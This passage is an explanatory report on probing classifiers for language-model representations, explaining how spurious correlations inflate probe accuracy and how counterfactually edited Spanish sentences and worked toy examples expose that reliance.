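# Correlational and causal probes: why probe accuracy can overstate what language-model representations encode

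## What is a probe, and what does its accuracy measure?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Probes are a standard tool for studying these numbers, which have no obvious meaning to a human reader. When a probe predicts the property accurately, researchers often conclude that the model "encodes" it. That conclusion can overstate what the model represents, because a probe can also be accurate by detecting something else that accompanies the property in the data.

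Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, and its articles and adjectives agree with it. In the sentence *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("The talented programmer wrote the code"), *programador* is masculine, so it takes *el* and *talentoso*. If the programmer is a woman, the subject becomes *la programadora talentosa*. A gender probe receives only the vector, or list of numbers, that a language model has computed for *programador*, and outputs "masculine" or "feminine". The sentence comes from *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, in which Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) probed three language models for the gender and number of Spanish nouns. They call the probed noun the focus noun.

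### From a sentence to a score

Researchers start with a trained language model and freeze its weights so that training the probe cannot change them. They then run a sentence through the model, which computes a vector, called a representation, for each word or word fragment at each layer. In the base size of BERT, a 2018 model often used in probing studies, each vector has 768 entries. A word's representation also depends on the neighbouring words, so the vector for *programador* may contain information about *talentoso* and *código*.

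Researchers also have to choose which vector to probe. Amini and colleagues probed the vector at the focus noun and, separately, one meant to summarise the whole sentence. They took the summary vector from a special token that stands for the whole input in BERT and RoBERTa, and from the last token of the sentence in GPT-2.

Repeating this over an annotated corpus yields a list of pairs, each a vector *r* with the correct gender beside it. Researchers put some pairs aside and fit the probe to the rest. A common choice is logistic regression, which computes

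P(feminine | *r*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*r* + *b*)).

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the correct labels in the training pairs as probable as possible. The result is a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with "feminine" on one side and "masculine" on the other. A linear support vector machine also draws a flat boundary, but picks the one that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. Amini and colleagues trained both kinds of probe. Researchers then test the probe on the held-out set, the pairs they kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs it labels correctly.

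Researchers test a probe on held-out examples because it can memorise its training data. A logistic regression on BERT vectors has 769 parameters, so with a thousand or so training nouns, it can memorise the labels of many of those nouns, which does not help it classify new ones.

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) expresses a probe's accuracy as a function of the probe, the language model, the data used to train the language model, and the data used to train and test the probe. A different probing dataset can therefore produce a different accuracy from the same frozen model.

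### What counts as a high score

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, which we can't tell without a comparison. The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy obtained by always predicting the most frequent label. In the training and development parts of AnCora, one of the two Spanish corpora that Amini and colleagues used, their gender data contain 1,029 masculine and 203 feminine focus nouns, so always answering "masculine" is right 83.5% of the time. In GSD, the other corpus, the counts are 403 and 135, and the same strategy is right 74.9% of the time. For grammatical number, the majority baseline is just under 70% in both corpora, since singulars outnumber plurals by only about two to one. An accuracy of 84% would therefore be respectable for number but would barely beat the baseline for gender in AnCora.

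Strictly speaking, chance is the accuracy of guessing at random, which is 50% for two equally frequent labels. It equals the majority baseline only when the labels are balanced.

Beating the majority baseline is still a weak result. Some studies run the same probe on a network with random weights, and Belinkov reports that it can decode a good deal even there. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a small simulation in which a linear probe was trained to recover two hidden coordinates from a network's output. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained. The paper's main experiments concern vision models, but the argument applies to any rich set of features. If a vector contains enough varied functions of the input, some weighted sum of them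 will approximate almost any smooth target.

### Why ordinary testing misses a shared correlation

Another sentence in the Spanish study is *La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés* ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies"). In an ordinary corpus, the subject of *dio a luz* is nearly always feminine. A probe applied to the vector for the whole sentence could therefore label such cases correctly using information about childbirth, whether or not the vector encodes the noun's gender.

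If we split the corpus at random into training and held-out sets, both will contain sentences about childbirth with feminine subjects, so the rule "childbirth, therefore feminine" will work on both. Held-out accuracy estimates how well the probe will do on more data from the same source, where this shortcut also works. A larger held-out set would only make the estimate more precise.

The link between childbirth and feminine nouns is a spurious correlation, which is an association between the property and its context (everything else in the input) that holds in the dataset but breaks when only one of them changes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which a feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it helps to predict the concept but isn't causally necessary for it. A spurious correlation need not be accidental, and it can help a probe guess the property, but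 it is a mistake to treat that guess as evidence about how the model represents grammatical gender.

One remedy is to test the probe on data from another source. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend test data that differ from the training data along dimensions relevant to the task. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed a baseline that used only the words when the prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. But a new source helps only if it lacks the correlation. A second Spanish corpus will also have women giving birth, so breaking that correlation requires deliberate intervention.

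### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally have determined it. The standard illustration, which Woodward (2007) uses, is the barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm; the reading does not cause the storm. Suppose that pressure is low on one day in five, that storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days, and that the barometer is never wrong. Then

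P(storm | low reading) = 0.80.

If someone turns the needle to "low" by hand on days picked at random, storms arrive at their ordinary rate:

P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20.

The *do* in the second line is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that, in a causal diagram, it means removing every arrow that points into the variable and then fixing the variable's value. The gap between 0.80 and 0.20 is the part of the association that comes from air pressure.

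In the causal model of Amini and colleagues, the meaning a writer wants to convey influences both the gender of the focus noun and the rest of the sentence. Mentions of childbirth are therefore more common near feminine nouns in a corpus, but changing a noun to feminine by hand leaves the rest of the sentence as it was.

A counterfactual applies the same idea to a single case. It is the sentence as it would have been if the noun had the other gender. The counterfactual for the programmer sentence is *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. The article and adjective change with the noun because Spanish grammar makes them depend on its gender, while the *el* before *código* stays because it belongs to a different noun. The counterfactual for the sentence about the woman with six babies is *El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés*, which is odd but grammatical, and a probe that relies on the mention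 of childbirth to predict gender will get it wrong.

An original and its altered copy form a counterfactual pair, and a dataset containing both the originals and their copies is a counterfactually augmented set. Every gender pair has one masculine and one feminine member, so the majority baseline in such a set is exactly 50%. In the Spanish study, gender probes on whole-sentence vectors scored above 90% on the original data and around 60% on the augmented data.

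Ordinary held-out accuracy could not have revealed this. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) ranks causal questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Researchers who train and test a probe on unaltered text get information only about associations.

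### Three claims behind "the model encodes gender"

Belinkov dates the earliest probing work to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In 2016 Xing Shi and colleagues did the same with the internal states of a machine translation system, to find out how much syntax it had learned without being explicitly taught. Between 2016 and 2018 several groups extended the method to sentence vectors, under names such as "auxiliary prediction" and "diagnostic classification", while Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed it for image models. Many of these researchers largely assumed that a classifier's score showed what the representation contained. Alexis Conneau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a successful tense classifier meant the model was storing readable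 tense information. Yossi Adi and colleagues had earlier inferred that if a classifier failed to predict a property, the property was not encoded, or at least not in a useful way. By 2019 researchers were publishing systematic doubts about such inferences.

Part of the difficulty is that "the model encodes gender" can make at least three different claims.

In the weakest sense of "encode", a vector encodes a noun's gender if someone given the vector can predict the gender better than a baseline does. Held-out accuracy is direct evidence of this, and good evidence for data from the same source. Some researchers think "encode" should mean nothing more. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), for example, defines the aim of probing as estimating how much information, in any form, the vector carries about the property.

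A claim about sensitivity goes further, and holds that the vector changes when only the gender changes. Testing it takes a counterfactual pair. Amini and colleagues write the change as a difference,

Δ(ℓ, *z*) = *r*(masculine, ℓ, *z*) − *r*(feminine, ℓ, *z*),

where ℓ is the noun's dictionary form and *z* the context, both the same in the two terms. At the focus noun itself some difference is close to guaranteed, because the model has received a different word. The more interesting matter is whether the difference points in a similar direction from one sentence to the next, so that a single probe can detect it in all of them.

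A probe can predict gender from a vector that is not sensitive to it. Suppose a sentence vector records only the topic. If topic and gender are correlated in the corpus, a probe on this vector will beat the majority baseline, even though Δ is zero for every pair. A probe can also fail when the vectors are sensitive to gender. If gender shifts each noun's vector in a different direction, a linear probe may fail on nouns that were missing from its training data.

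The strongest of the three claims is that the model uses the information about gender in the vector, meaning that its output depends on that information. An example is when the model fills a blank after *El programador* with either *talentoso* or *talentosa*. We cannot tell from a probe's accuracy whether this claim is true, because the accuracy is calculated without the model's output. Belinkov lists this as one of the method's main limitations. Evidence of use has to come from experiments that alter the model's internal states.

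Philosophers tend to require still more before they call something a representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria: the model's internal states bear information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and a state can misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters for explaining mistakes. Suppose BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a vector can misrepresent a word and the error can affect what the model does next. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't insist that they form a strict definition.

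### Two meanings of "causal probe"

Amini and colleagues define a causal probe as one whose training data include counterfactual examples. They contrast it with a correlational probe, also called a standard probe, which is trained on the data as collected, with its correlations intact. Both are ordinary classifiers, and neither changes the language model.

Elsewhere, "causal probing" usually means a different kind of experiment. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a sentence about a boy and a door in which the verb is left blank. Researchers train a probe to read the subject's number from the model's vector at the blank. They use the probe to edit the vector until the probe classifies it as plural, then put the edited vector back into the model and run the remaining layers. If the model's preference changes from "opens"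 to "open", that is evidence that it uses number to choose the verb. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) defines causal probing in the same way. This kind of experiment tests whether the model uses the information, which a classifier's score cannot show.

The editing method still depends on probes, and therefore on the data used to train them. Canby and colleagues check their edits with separate probes. They selected training sentences for these probes in which the subject's grammatical number was independent of that of another noun just before the verb, since a probe might otherwise have relied partly on the wrong noun.

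From here on, this report uses "causal probe" only as Amini and colleagues do, to mean a classifier trained on a counterfactually augmented set. It calls editing a model's vectors a "representation intervention." "Causal" refers to how researchers built the probe's training data. The classifier is the same weighted sum as before, and a high score is no evidence that the model uses gender.

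## How does a correlation in the data raise a probe's accuracy?

Suppose again that a sentence vector records only the topic, and that there are just two topics. In the corpus, nine in ten sentences on the first topic have a feminine focus noun, and nine in ten on the second have a masculine one. A probe trained on these vectors will predict "feminine" for the first topic and "masculine" for the second, and it will be right 90% of the time.

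We can augment the data with a counterfactual copy of each example, changing the gender of the focus noun but not the topic. Each copy has the same vector as its original, so the probe gives both the same answer. Because their correct labels are opposite, the probe gets exactly one of each pair right and scores 50% on the augmented set.

When a set has equal numbers of originals and copies,

accuracy on the augmented set = (accuracy on the originals + accuracy on the copies) / 2.

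The probe's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on the originals and on the copies, (90% + 10%) / 2 = 50%. It scores far below chance on the copies because it is wrong about a copy whenever it was right about the original. By the same arithmetic, the whole-sentence gender probes in the Spanish study, which fell from above 90% to around 60%, must have scored about 30% or lower on the copies, in which Amini and colleagues had changed the noun's gender.

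A probe that is 90% accurate on the originals could be anywhere from 45% to 95% accurate on the augmented set. We can't tell where in that range it falls without knowing what it relies on.

### When the context is the better guide

A vector that contains nothing about the property is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the vector has two entries. One records the noun's gender but is wrong 20% of the time, and the other records the topic, which still matches the gender in 90% of sentences. The errors are independent, and both genders are equally common.

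When the two entries disagree, the topic entry is right more often (69% of the time), so the most accurate probe uses only the topic entry. It scores 90% on the originals and 50% on the augmented set. A probe that used only the gender entry would score 80% on both, if that entry is as reliable for the copies as for the originals. A researcher who compared the two probes on ordinary held-out data would choose the one that ignores gender.

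In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) treat it as established that ordinary training will make a probe use a feature of the context if that feature makes the probe more accurate. They then prove the stronger result that a probe may use the context even when the property alone would give it 100% accuracy.

### When the property alone would be enough

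A probe's accuracy cannot rule out that it uses the context, even when using the context would not make it more accurate. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example. Let *T* be 1 if an input has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let *N* be 1 or 0 depending on some feature of the context. One probe computes the score *T*, and another computes *T* + 0.5*N*. Under the second, inputs with the property score 1 or 1.5, and inputs without it score 0 or 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 separates the two groups perfectly under either formula, but only the second score changes when *N* changes.

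Many boundaries can fit the same training data perfectly, and the training method determines which of them the probe ends up with. For a linear support vector machine it is the one with the widest margin, or distance to the nearest training vector. Lemma 3.1 of Kumar and colleagues gives conditions under which that boundary always puts some weight on the context:

- The representation is frozen and "disentangled", meaning that some entries of the vector depend on the property and the remaining entries hold the context.
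- The property entries alone are enough to separate the two labels perfectly with a flat boundary.
- Among the training vectors nearest to the best property-only boundary, the context entries alone also separate the labels.
- The vectors are centred on zero, so the boundary passes through the origin.

To prove it, Kumar and colleagues start with the best property-only probe and tilt its boundary by a small angle θ (in radians), so that the context counts a little. For the nearest vectors, the part of the distance that comes from the property shrinks by a factor of cos θ, a fractional loss of about θ²/2. The context adds an amount proportional to sin θ, or about θ. With θ = 0.1 (about six degrees), the loss is 0.5% of the old distance, while the gain is about 10% of the distance the context provides. For a small enough angle, the gain is always larger than the loss, so the nearest vectors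 end up further from the boundary.

Vectors that were further away may move closer if their context points the wrong way, but a small enough tilt still leaves them outside the old margin. The tilted boundary therefore has a wider margin than the property-only boundary, so the property-only boundary cannot be the one with the widest margin.

The third condition requires the context to match the label only for the vectors nearest to the boundary, which may be very few. Kumar and colleagues also prove a converse for vectors with a single property entry, showing that the widest-margin probe gives the context no weight if the context cannot separate the nearest vectors.

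### An example with eight points

Four training vectors, each of the form (property, context), are enough to illustrate the lemma. The positive examples are (1, 1.5) and (4, −1.5), and the negative examples are the same vectors with both signs flipped, (−1, −1.5) and (−4, 1.5).

The sign of the first entry gives the right label for all four vectors, but the sign of the second does so for only two, so a probe that used only the context would perform at chance. A probe that uses only the property scores 100% with a margin of 1, because (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5) lie at distance 1 from its boundary. The context matches the label for those two vectors, so the lemma applies.

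Tilting the boundary by 0.1 radians increases their distance from 1 to 1.14. The margin keeps growing until the tilt reaches 45 degrees, where the probe weights the two entries equally. The distances are then

(1 + 1.5) / √2 = 1.77 and (4 − 1.5) / √2 = 1.77.

At angles beyond 45 degrees, the point (4, −1.5) is too close to the boundary, so 45 degrees gives the widest margin. The trained probe outputs "positive" when property + context is above zero.

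To make the counterfactual copies, flip the sign of the property entry, keep the context entry, and reverse the label.

| | Vector | Correct label | Property + context | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1.5) | positive | 2.5 | right |
| Original | (4, −1.5) | positive | 2.5 | right |
| Original | (−1, −1.5) | negative | −2.5 | right |
| Original | (−4, 1.5) | negative | −2.5 | right |
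| Copy | (−1, 1.5) | negative | 0.5 | wrong |
| Copy | (−4, −1.5) | negative | −5.5 | right |
| Copy | (1, −1.5) | positive | −0.5 | wrong |
| Copy | (4, 1.5) | positive | 5.5 | right |

The probe scores 100% on the originals, 50% on the copies and 75% on the augmented set. It misclassifies the two copies whose property entry is small enough for the context to outweigh it. The property entry alone is enough to label all eight vectors correctly, so the mistakes come from the probe's weights.

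If we retrain the probe on all eight points, the vectors nearest to the property-only boundary include (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5). Both are positive but have opposite contexts, so any tilt that moves one away from the boundary brings the other closer. The widest-margin probe now uses the property alone and scores 100%. Its margin is 1, narrower than the first probe's 1.77 on the original points. Because a support vector machine maximises the margin, training on the original data favoured the first probe even though the property-only probe is better.

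### Probes trained with logistic regression

The lemma assumes a maximum-margin probe, but many researchers use logistic regression. When a flat boundary can separate the training data, logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary if it runs forever. Real training stops much sooner, and Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that stopping can itself make a classifier rely on context.

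In the simplest case, the property and the context each take the values 1 and −1. The property always equals the label, and the context equals the label with probability *p*. All four combinations of property and context occur in the data. A maximum-margin classifier gives the context no weight, however large *p* is, because the margin depends on where the points lie, not on how many examples lie at each point.

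Gradient descent is sensitive to the counts. At the start of training, every example has about the same influence, so the first step increases the weight on the property in proportion to 1 and the weight on the context in proportion to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. With *p* = 0.9, the context gets 0.8 times as much weight as the property. Later steps reduce the context's relative weight, but they get smaller as the training error falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved, for the closely related exponential loss, that the context's influence relative to the property's shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million. The rate also contains a factor that grows with *p* and is zero at *p* = 0.5, where the context has no association with the label.

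A probe can have this extra weight without making more mistakes. In the case with four combinations, the property has the larger weight throughout, so changing the property still changes the probe's answer. Accuracy falls only when the context entry is large enough, or the property entry small enough, for the context to determine the answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues also explain why maximum-margin classifiers rely on context in vectors with many entries. In their image data, fitting more training examples required larger weights, which mean a narrower margin. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the context for the many examples that follow the correlation and the other features only for the few that do not, and this reduces the weights more when the exceptions are rarer.

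*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes an extreme case. A linear model had access to one feature that predicted the label perfectly and another that was only a shortcut. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it still scored below 50% on the test data. It had learned to use the shortcut for most examples and had overfitted to the exceptions, on which its training error approached zero. Training for longer would do little to fix a probe that behaves this way.

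*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used synthetic datasets with two features, one more predictive and the other easier to extract. Linear models showed relatively little bias towards the easier feature, but adding a single hidden layer produced a bias. This result is compatible with the lemma, which establishes only that the weight on the context is not zero. The size of that weight depends on the data, so we need experiments to determine it.

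### Training a probe for a property that is missing

Kumar and colleagues tested how much a correlation alone can raise a probe's accuracy. They tried to build representations that excluded a property, then trained probes to predict that property from them.

The first dataset, Synthetic-Text, has 1,000 made-up sentences. Each contains ten words drawn at random, either from a list of number words such as "three" and "fifty" or from a list of other words such as "balloon" and "malfoy". Long sentences also have the word "pad" added ten times. The model has to detect number words, and the probe has to predict whether the sentence is long or short. The model adds up the words' GloVe embeddings, which are standard 100-entry vectors, and passes the sum through a small trained layer.

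The second dataset comes from MultiNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs. The model, a version of RoBERTa, classifies whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The probe predicts whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "nobody", "never" or "nothing". Negation words are more common in contradictions. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

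To keep the property out of the representation, they trained each model on examples that all had the same value of it. For MultiNLI, they used only pairs whose second sentence contained no negation words. Negation could not help the model recognise contradictions in those pairs, so training did not favour vectors that recorded it. They then froze the model and trained the probe on data in which the property varied.

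They controlled the strength of the correlation with a number κ (kappa), the share of examples in which the model's label and the probe's label agree:

κ = agreeing examples / all examples.

In MultiNLI, one label marks whether an example is a contradiction, and the other marks whether it contains a negation word. The labels agree when an example has both properties or neither, and κ is the share of examples in which they agree. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 each determines the other.

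At κ = 0.5 the probes scored about 50% on both datasets, as they should if the property is missing. Their accuracy rose with κ. A probe that detected only number words would score exactly κ when predicting sentence length, since the two labels agree in a fraction κ of the sentences. Someone whose probe scored near 90% after training on the κ = 0.9 data would probably conclude that the model encodes sentence length, although probes score near 50% on the same vectors when the correlation is absent.

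The score at κ = 0.5 is also the main evidence that the property was missing, but this evidence is limited, especially for RoBERTa, which had processed plenty of negated text before Kumar and colleagues adapted it to their task. A linear probe might have missed information that a more flexible one could find. The main finding still holds, because the accuracy rose while the model's weights stayed the same.

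In another experiment the vectors did contain the property. The probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5, and its accuracy rose further when the correlation was stronger. The correlation's effect is harder to recognise in practice in this case, because the conclusion that the vectors contain the property is true. The higher score still overstates the evidence for that conclusion, and a comparison between two models or layers could be wrong if a correlation helps one of them more.

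### Measuring the reliance with a spuriousness score

To estimate how far a probe depends on the context, Kumar and colleagues divide the examples into a majority group, in which the two labels agree, and a minority group, in which they disagree. A probe that relies on the context will do badly on the minority group. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − *A* / *A*\*|,

where *A* is the probe's accuracy on the minority group and *A*\* is the accuracy of a "clean" probe on the same group. They obtain the clean probe by training on examples that all have the same context label, such as contradictions only. With no variation in that label, the probe cannot use it as a cue.

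If the clean probe classifies 90% of the minority group correctly and the tested probe classifies 45% correctly, the score is |1 − 45/90| = 0.5. The score is 0 if both classify 90% correctly, and 1 if the tested probe gets every minority example wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on the minority group. If the probe with 45% accuracy on the minority group has 98% on the majority group, and κ is 0.9, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 45% = 92.7%. The clean probe has 90% accuracy on both groups, and therefore 90% overall, so it looks worse.

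In the experiments above, the probes' spuriousness scores rose with κ, including in the case that began at 94.5%. This supports the explanation that the extra accuracy came from the context. The score is an absolute value, so it does not show the direction of the difference. If the clean probe gets 90% of the minority group right, a probe that gets 99% and one that gets 81% both have a score of 0.1. It is best to report the probe's accuracy and the clean probe's accuracy along with the score.

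Kumar and colleagues compared the score with a more direct measure on Synthetic-Text, where the input is easy to edit. They changed the length of a sentence and recorded how much the number-word classifier's prediction moved. Across values of κ, the correlation between the two measures was 0.83 when they scrambled 10% of the labels and 0.95 when they scrambled 30%. This is encouraging, but they made the comparison only for the classifier for the model's own task, not for probes.

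The minority group consists of examples in which the correlation fails, so nobody has to write new sentences, but the researcher must know which feature of the context to label. Minority examples also become scarce as the correlation gets stronger. At κ = 0.9 a test set of 200 sentences contains only 20, and at κ = 1 it contains none. Counterfactual copies avoid both problems. Changing the property while keeping the rest of the sentence breaks the property's association with every feature of the context, including features that nobody has thought of.

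### Equally accurate probes in larger models

Kumar and colleagues used a toy encoder and models from 2018 and 2019. In a related test, Klein trained many linear probes on each of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One group of probes predicted whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, and the correlated feature was whether it was positive about the food. Klein set κ, the share of training reviews in which the two agreed, to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

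Klein then gave the probes pairs of reviews that gave the same opinion of the service but different opinions of the food. At a correlation of 0.9, some of the Qwen probes were statistically equivalent at ranking positive reviews above negative ones, but changing the food opinion moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between reviews with good and bad service. Other probes distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses'. On Qwen, 65 of these probes matched the best one, but changing the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations.

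Klein's experiments with Amazon reviews separate the correlation in the probe's training data from the correlation in ordinary text. Reviewers refer to themselves ("I", "my") about equally often in positive and negative reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. When Klein selected training reviews so that either feature matched the sentiment 90% of the time, the probes relied more on first-person words than on negation. Typical shifts were 12% to 17% for first-person words and 5% to 6% for negation. With uncorrelated training data, the average shift in one direction mostly disappeared for gender and first-person wording and shrank for food.

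The exact sizes of the shifts are less certain than the pattern, particularly for the restaurant reviews. Klein used two language models to reject faulty edits, and both accepted only 41% of the 210 food edits. The shifts were even larger when Klein kept all 210.

Balancing the labels does not by itself remove the correlation. The linear probes in *Probing the Probes* had equal numbers of positive and negative training examples, but they still often achieved high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompanied the concept.

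### When property and context overlap in the vector

The lemma assumes a frozen representation. Ordinary probing satisfies this assumption because researchers already freeze the model. The assumption matters more for methods that train the model and the probe together, and Kumar and colleagues list it as a limitation of their theory.

Disentanglement is a stronger assumption than necessary, and no one expects a language model to put gender in one set of entries and everything else in another. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that rotating all the vectors makes no difference to classifiers of this kind, so the property and the context may be spread over every entry, as long as they lie along perpendicular directions.

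Real directions can be far from perpendicular. Klein found cosines between 0.65 and 0.83 for the directions for service and food, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The lemma does not cover such vectors, and their overlap means that a probe can also respond to the context when the data has no correlation.

In a simple model, each vector is *T***u** + *N***v** plus noise, where *T* and *N* are the values (0 or 1) of the property and the correlated feature, and **u** and **v** are their directions, each of length 1. The simplest linear probe uses the average positive vector minus the average negative vector as its weights. In balanced data, where *T* and *N* are unrelated, the contributions of *N* cancel and the weights equal **u**. Changing *T* from 0 to 1 moves the score by 1, but changing *N* from 0 to 1 still moves it by **u**·**v**, the cosine between the directions. If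 the cosine is 0.7, the correlated feature has 70% as much effect on the score as the property does.

Klein simulated vectors of this form with 256 entries. When the directions were perpendicular, raising the training correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the probes' sensitivity to *N* from about 0 to about 0.75 of the gap between the classes. Increasing the overlap raised the sensitivity by 0.83 to 0.87 even with uncorrelated training data. The probes' scores for ranking positives above negatives, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, changed by at most 0.03, so the problem would barely have shown up in an ordinary evaluation.

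The simulated vectors were very noisy, and a probe can compensate more when there is less noise. Logistic regression can then learn weights that are nearly perpendicular to **v**, though they respond less strongly to the property. This may be why Klein's logistic probes picked up much less of the overlap in the restaurant reviews, where the property was much easier to predict than in the simulation.

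## How are counterfactual test sentences made?

Researchers can break a correlation between a property and its context by editing either one.

Replacing the woman who gave birth with a man changes the gender, so a gender probe's prediction should change. Researchers can instead keep the woman and change what she did, as in *La mujer compró 6 libros* ("The woman bought 6 books"). The correct label is still "feminine", so the prediction should stay the same. Klein edited the context in this way by changing a reviewer's opinion of the food but not of the service.

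A probe that relies only on childbirth fails both tests. The tests can give different results when a sentence contains several cues, as in *La mujer dio a luz y llamó a su marido* ("The woman gave birth and called her husband"). If we replace the birth with a purchase, a probe that relies on the husband will still pass. If we change the woman to a man, both cues point to the wrong answer. Editing the context tests one cue at a time, while editing the property tests both at once, so a failure doesn't show which cue the probe relied on.

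### Editing a Spanish sentence

Amini and colleagues make counterfactual sentences by changing the property being probed. They build on 2019 work by Ran Zmigrod and colleagues, who used altered sentences to reduce gender bias, and they describe their procedure as less complex. Both of their corpora, AnCora and GSD, are treebanks, in which every sentence has a dependency tree linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In *El programador talentoso escribió el código*, a program can use these links to work out which *el* to change.

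The procedure is a set of hand-written rules:

1. Go through the tree, following each branch to its end before starting the next, until you reach a noun.
2. To change gender, check that the noun is animate, meaning that it refers to a person or an animal. Amini and colleagues looked this up in Open Multilingual WordNet, a lexical database. To change number, skip this check.
3. Make a copy of the sentence and put the noun's other form in it, such as *programadora* for *programador*.
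4. Reinflect the words that agree with the noun, so that *el* becomes *la* and *talentoso* becomes *talentosa*. The rules also cover contractions, since *al programador* ("to the programmer") has to become *a la programadora*.
5. Leave the other words as they are and go on to the next noun.

Each copy changes only one focus noun, so a sentence with several nouns can produce several copies. Changing number in the programmer sentence gives *Los programadores talentosos escribieron el código*, with several programmers, and *El programador talentoso escribió los códigos*, with several codes. Changing gender gives only one copy, because *código* is inanimate.

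Changing a subject's number also changes the verb, so *escribió* becomes *escribieron* in the first of those copies. Changing the subject's gender doesn't affect *escribió*. The verb is above its subject in the tree, so finding it requires searching up the tree as well as down.

### The causal graph

What to change in a sentence and what to keep follow from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Amini and colleagues' graph has five kinds of variable: the meaning the writer wants to convey, the lemmas (dictionary forms) of the words, their grammatical features, the word forms on the page, and the language model's vectors.

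The meaning influences both the lemmas and the features. A lemma can also influence a feature, because some nouns have only one gender. Lemmas and features together determine the word forms, and the model computes its vectors from those forms.

The graph does not treat every word's gender as a separate feature. *Talentoso* is masculine only because *programador* is, so its gender follows from the noun's. In the programmer sentence, only *programador* and *código* have features of their own. For a sentence of *T* words, Amini and colleagues write the probability of the word forms as a product:

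P(forms | features, lemmas) = P(*f*₁ | *d*₁, ℓ₁) × … × P(*f*_T | *d*_T, ℓ_T).

Here *f*ₜ is the form of word *t*, ℓₜ is its lemma, and *d*ₜ is the set of features that affect the word's form according to the dependency tree. That set includes the gender of *programador* for *talentoso* and the gender of *código* for the second *el*.

The intervention do(gender = feminine) sets the focus noun's gender to feminine and removes the causal arrows to it from the meaning and the noun's lemma. The change then passes along the remaining arrows to the noun, the article, the adjective and finally the vectors. The context, which consists of the lemmas and independent features of all the other words, does not change.

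A probe that detects gender from the article *la* will still classify the copy correctly, because the article has changed too. We can use the copies to test whether a probe depends on parts of the sentence that gender does not affect, but not to tell whether it depends on the noun or on the words that agree with it.

### Why bridges are excluded

*Puente* ("bridge") is always masculine. Amini and colleagues leave out such nouns because they violate positivity, a condition in causal inference that requires every value of the property to be possible in every case under study. For gender, this means

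P(masculine | lemma) > 0 and P(feminine | lemma) > 0.

For *puente* ("bridge"), the second probability is zero. To get a feminine noun, we would have to replace *puente* with a word that means something else, such as *carretera* ("road"), and then we could not tell whether a change in the vector came from the gender or the new meaning.

Some animate nouns raise the same difficulty. *Padre* ("father") and *madre* ("mother") are separate words, but Amini and colleagues treat them as the masculine and feminine forms of a hypothetical lemma that means parenthood. Changing *mujer* to *hombre* in the childbirth sentence requires a similar assumption.

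The restriction to animate nouns removes most of the data. The training and development parts of AnCora contain 21,294 usable focus nouns for number but only 1,232 for gender. In GSD, the figures are 13,134 and 538.

Editing the gender of an animate noun always changes both its grammar and its meaning. *Programadora*, for example, is grammatically feminine and also tells the reader that the programmer is a woman. A vector could change because of either, so results for programmers may not hold for nouns like *puente* ("bridge"), whose gender is only grammatical. Researchers can still study *puente* by editing its context, for example by putting the word in sentences where feminine nouns are more common.

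### Keeping the odd sentences

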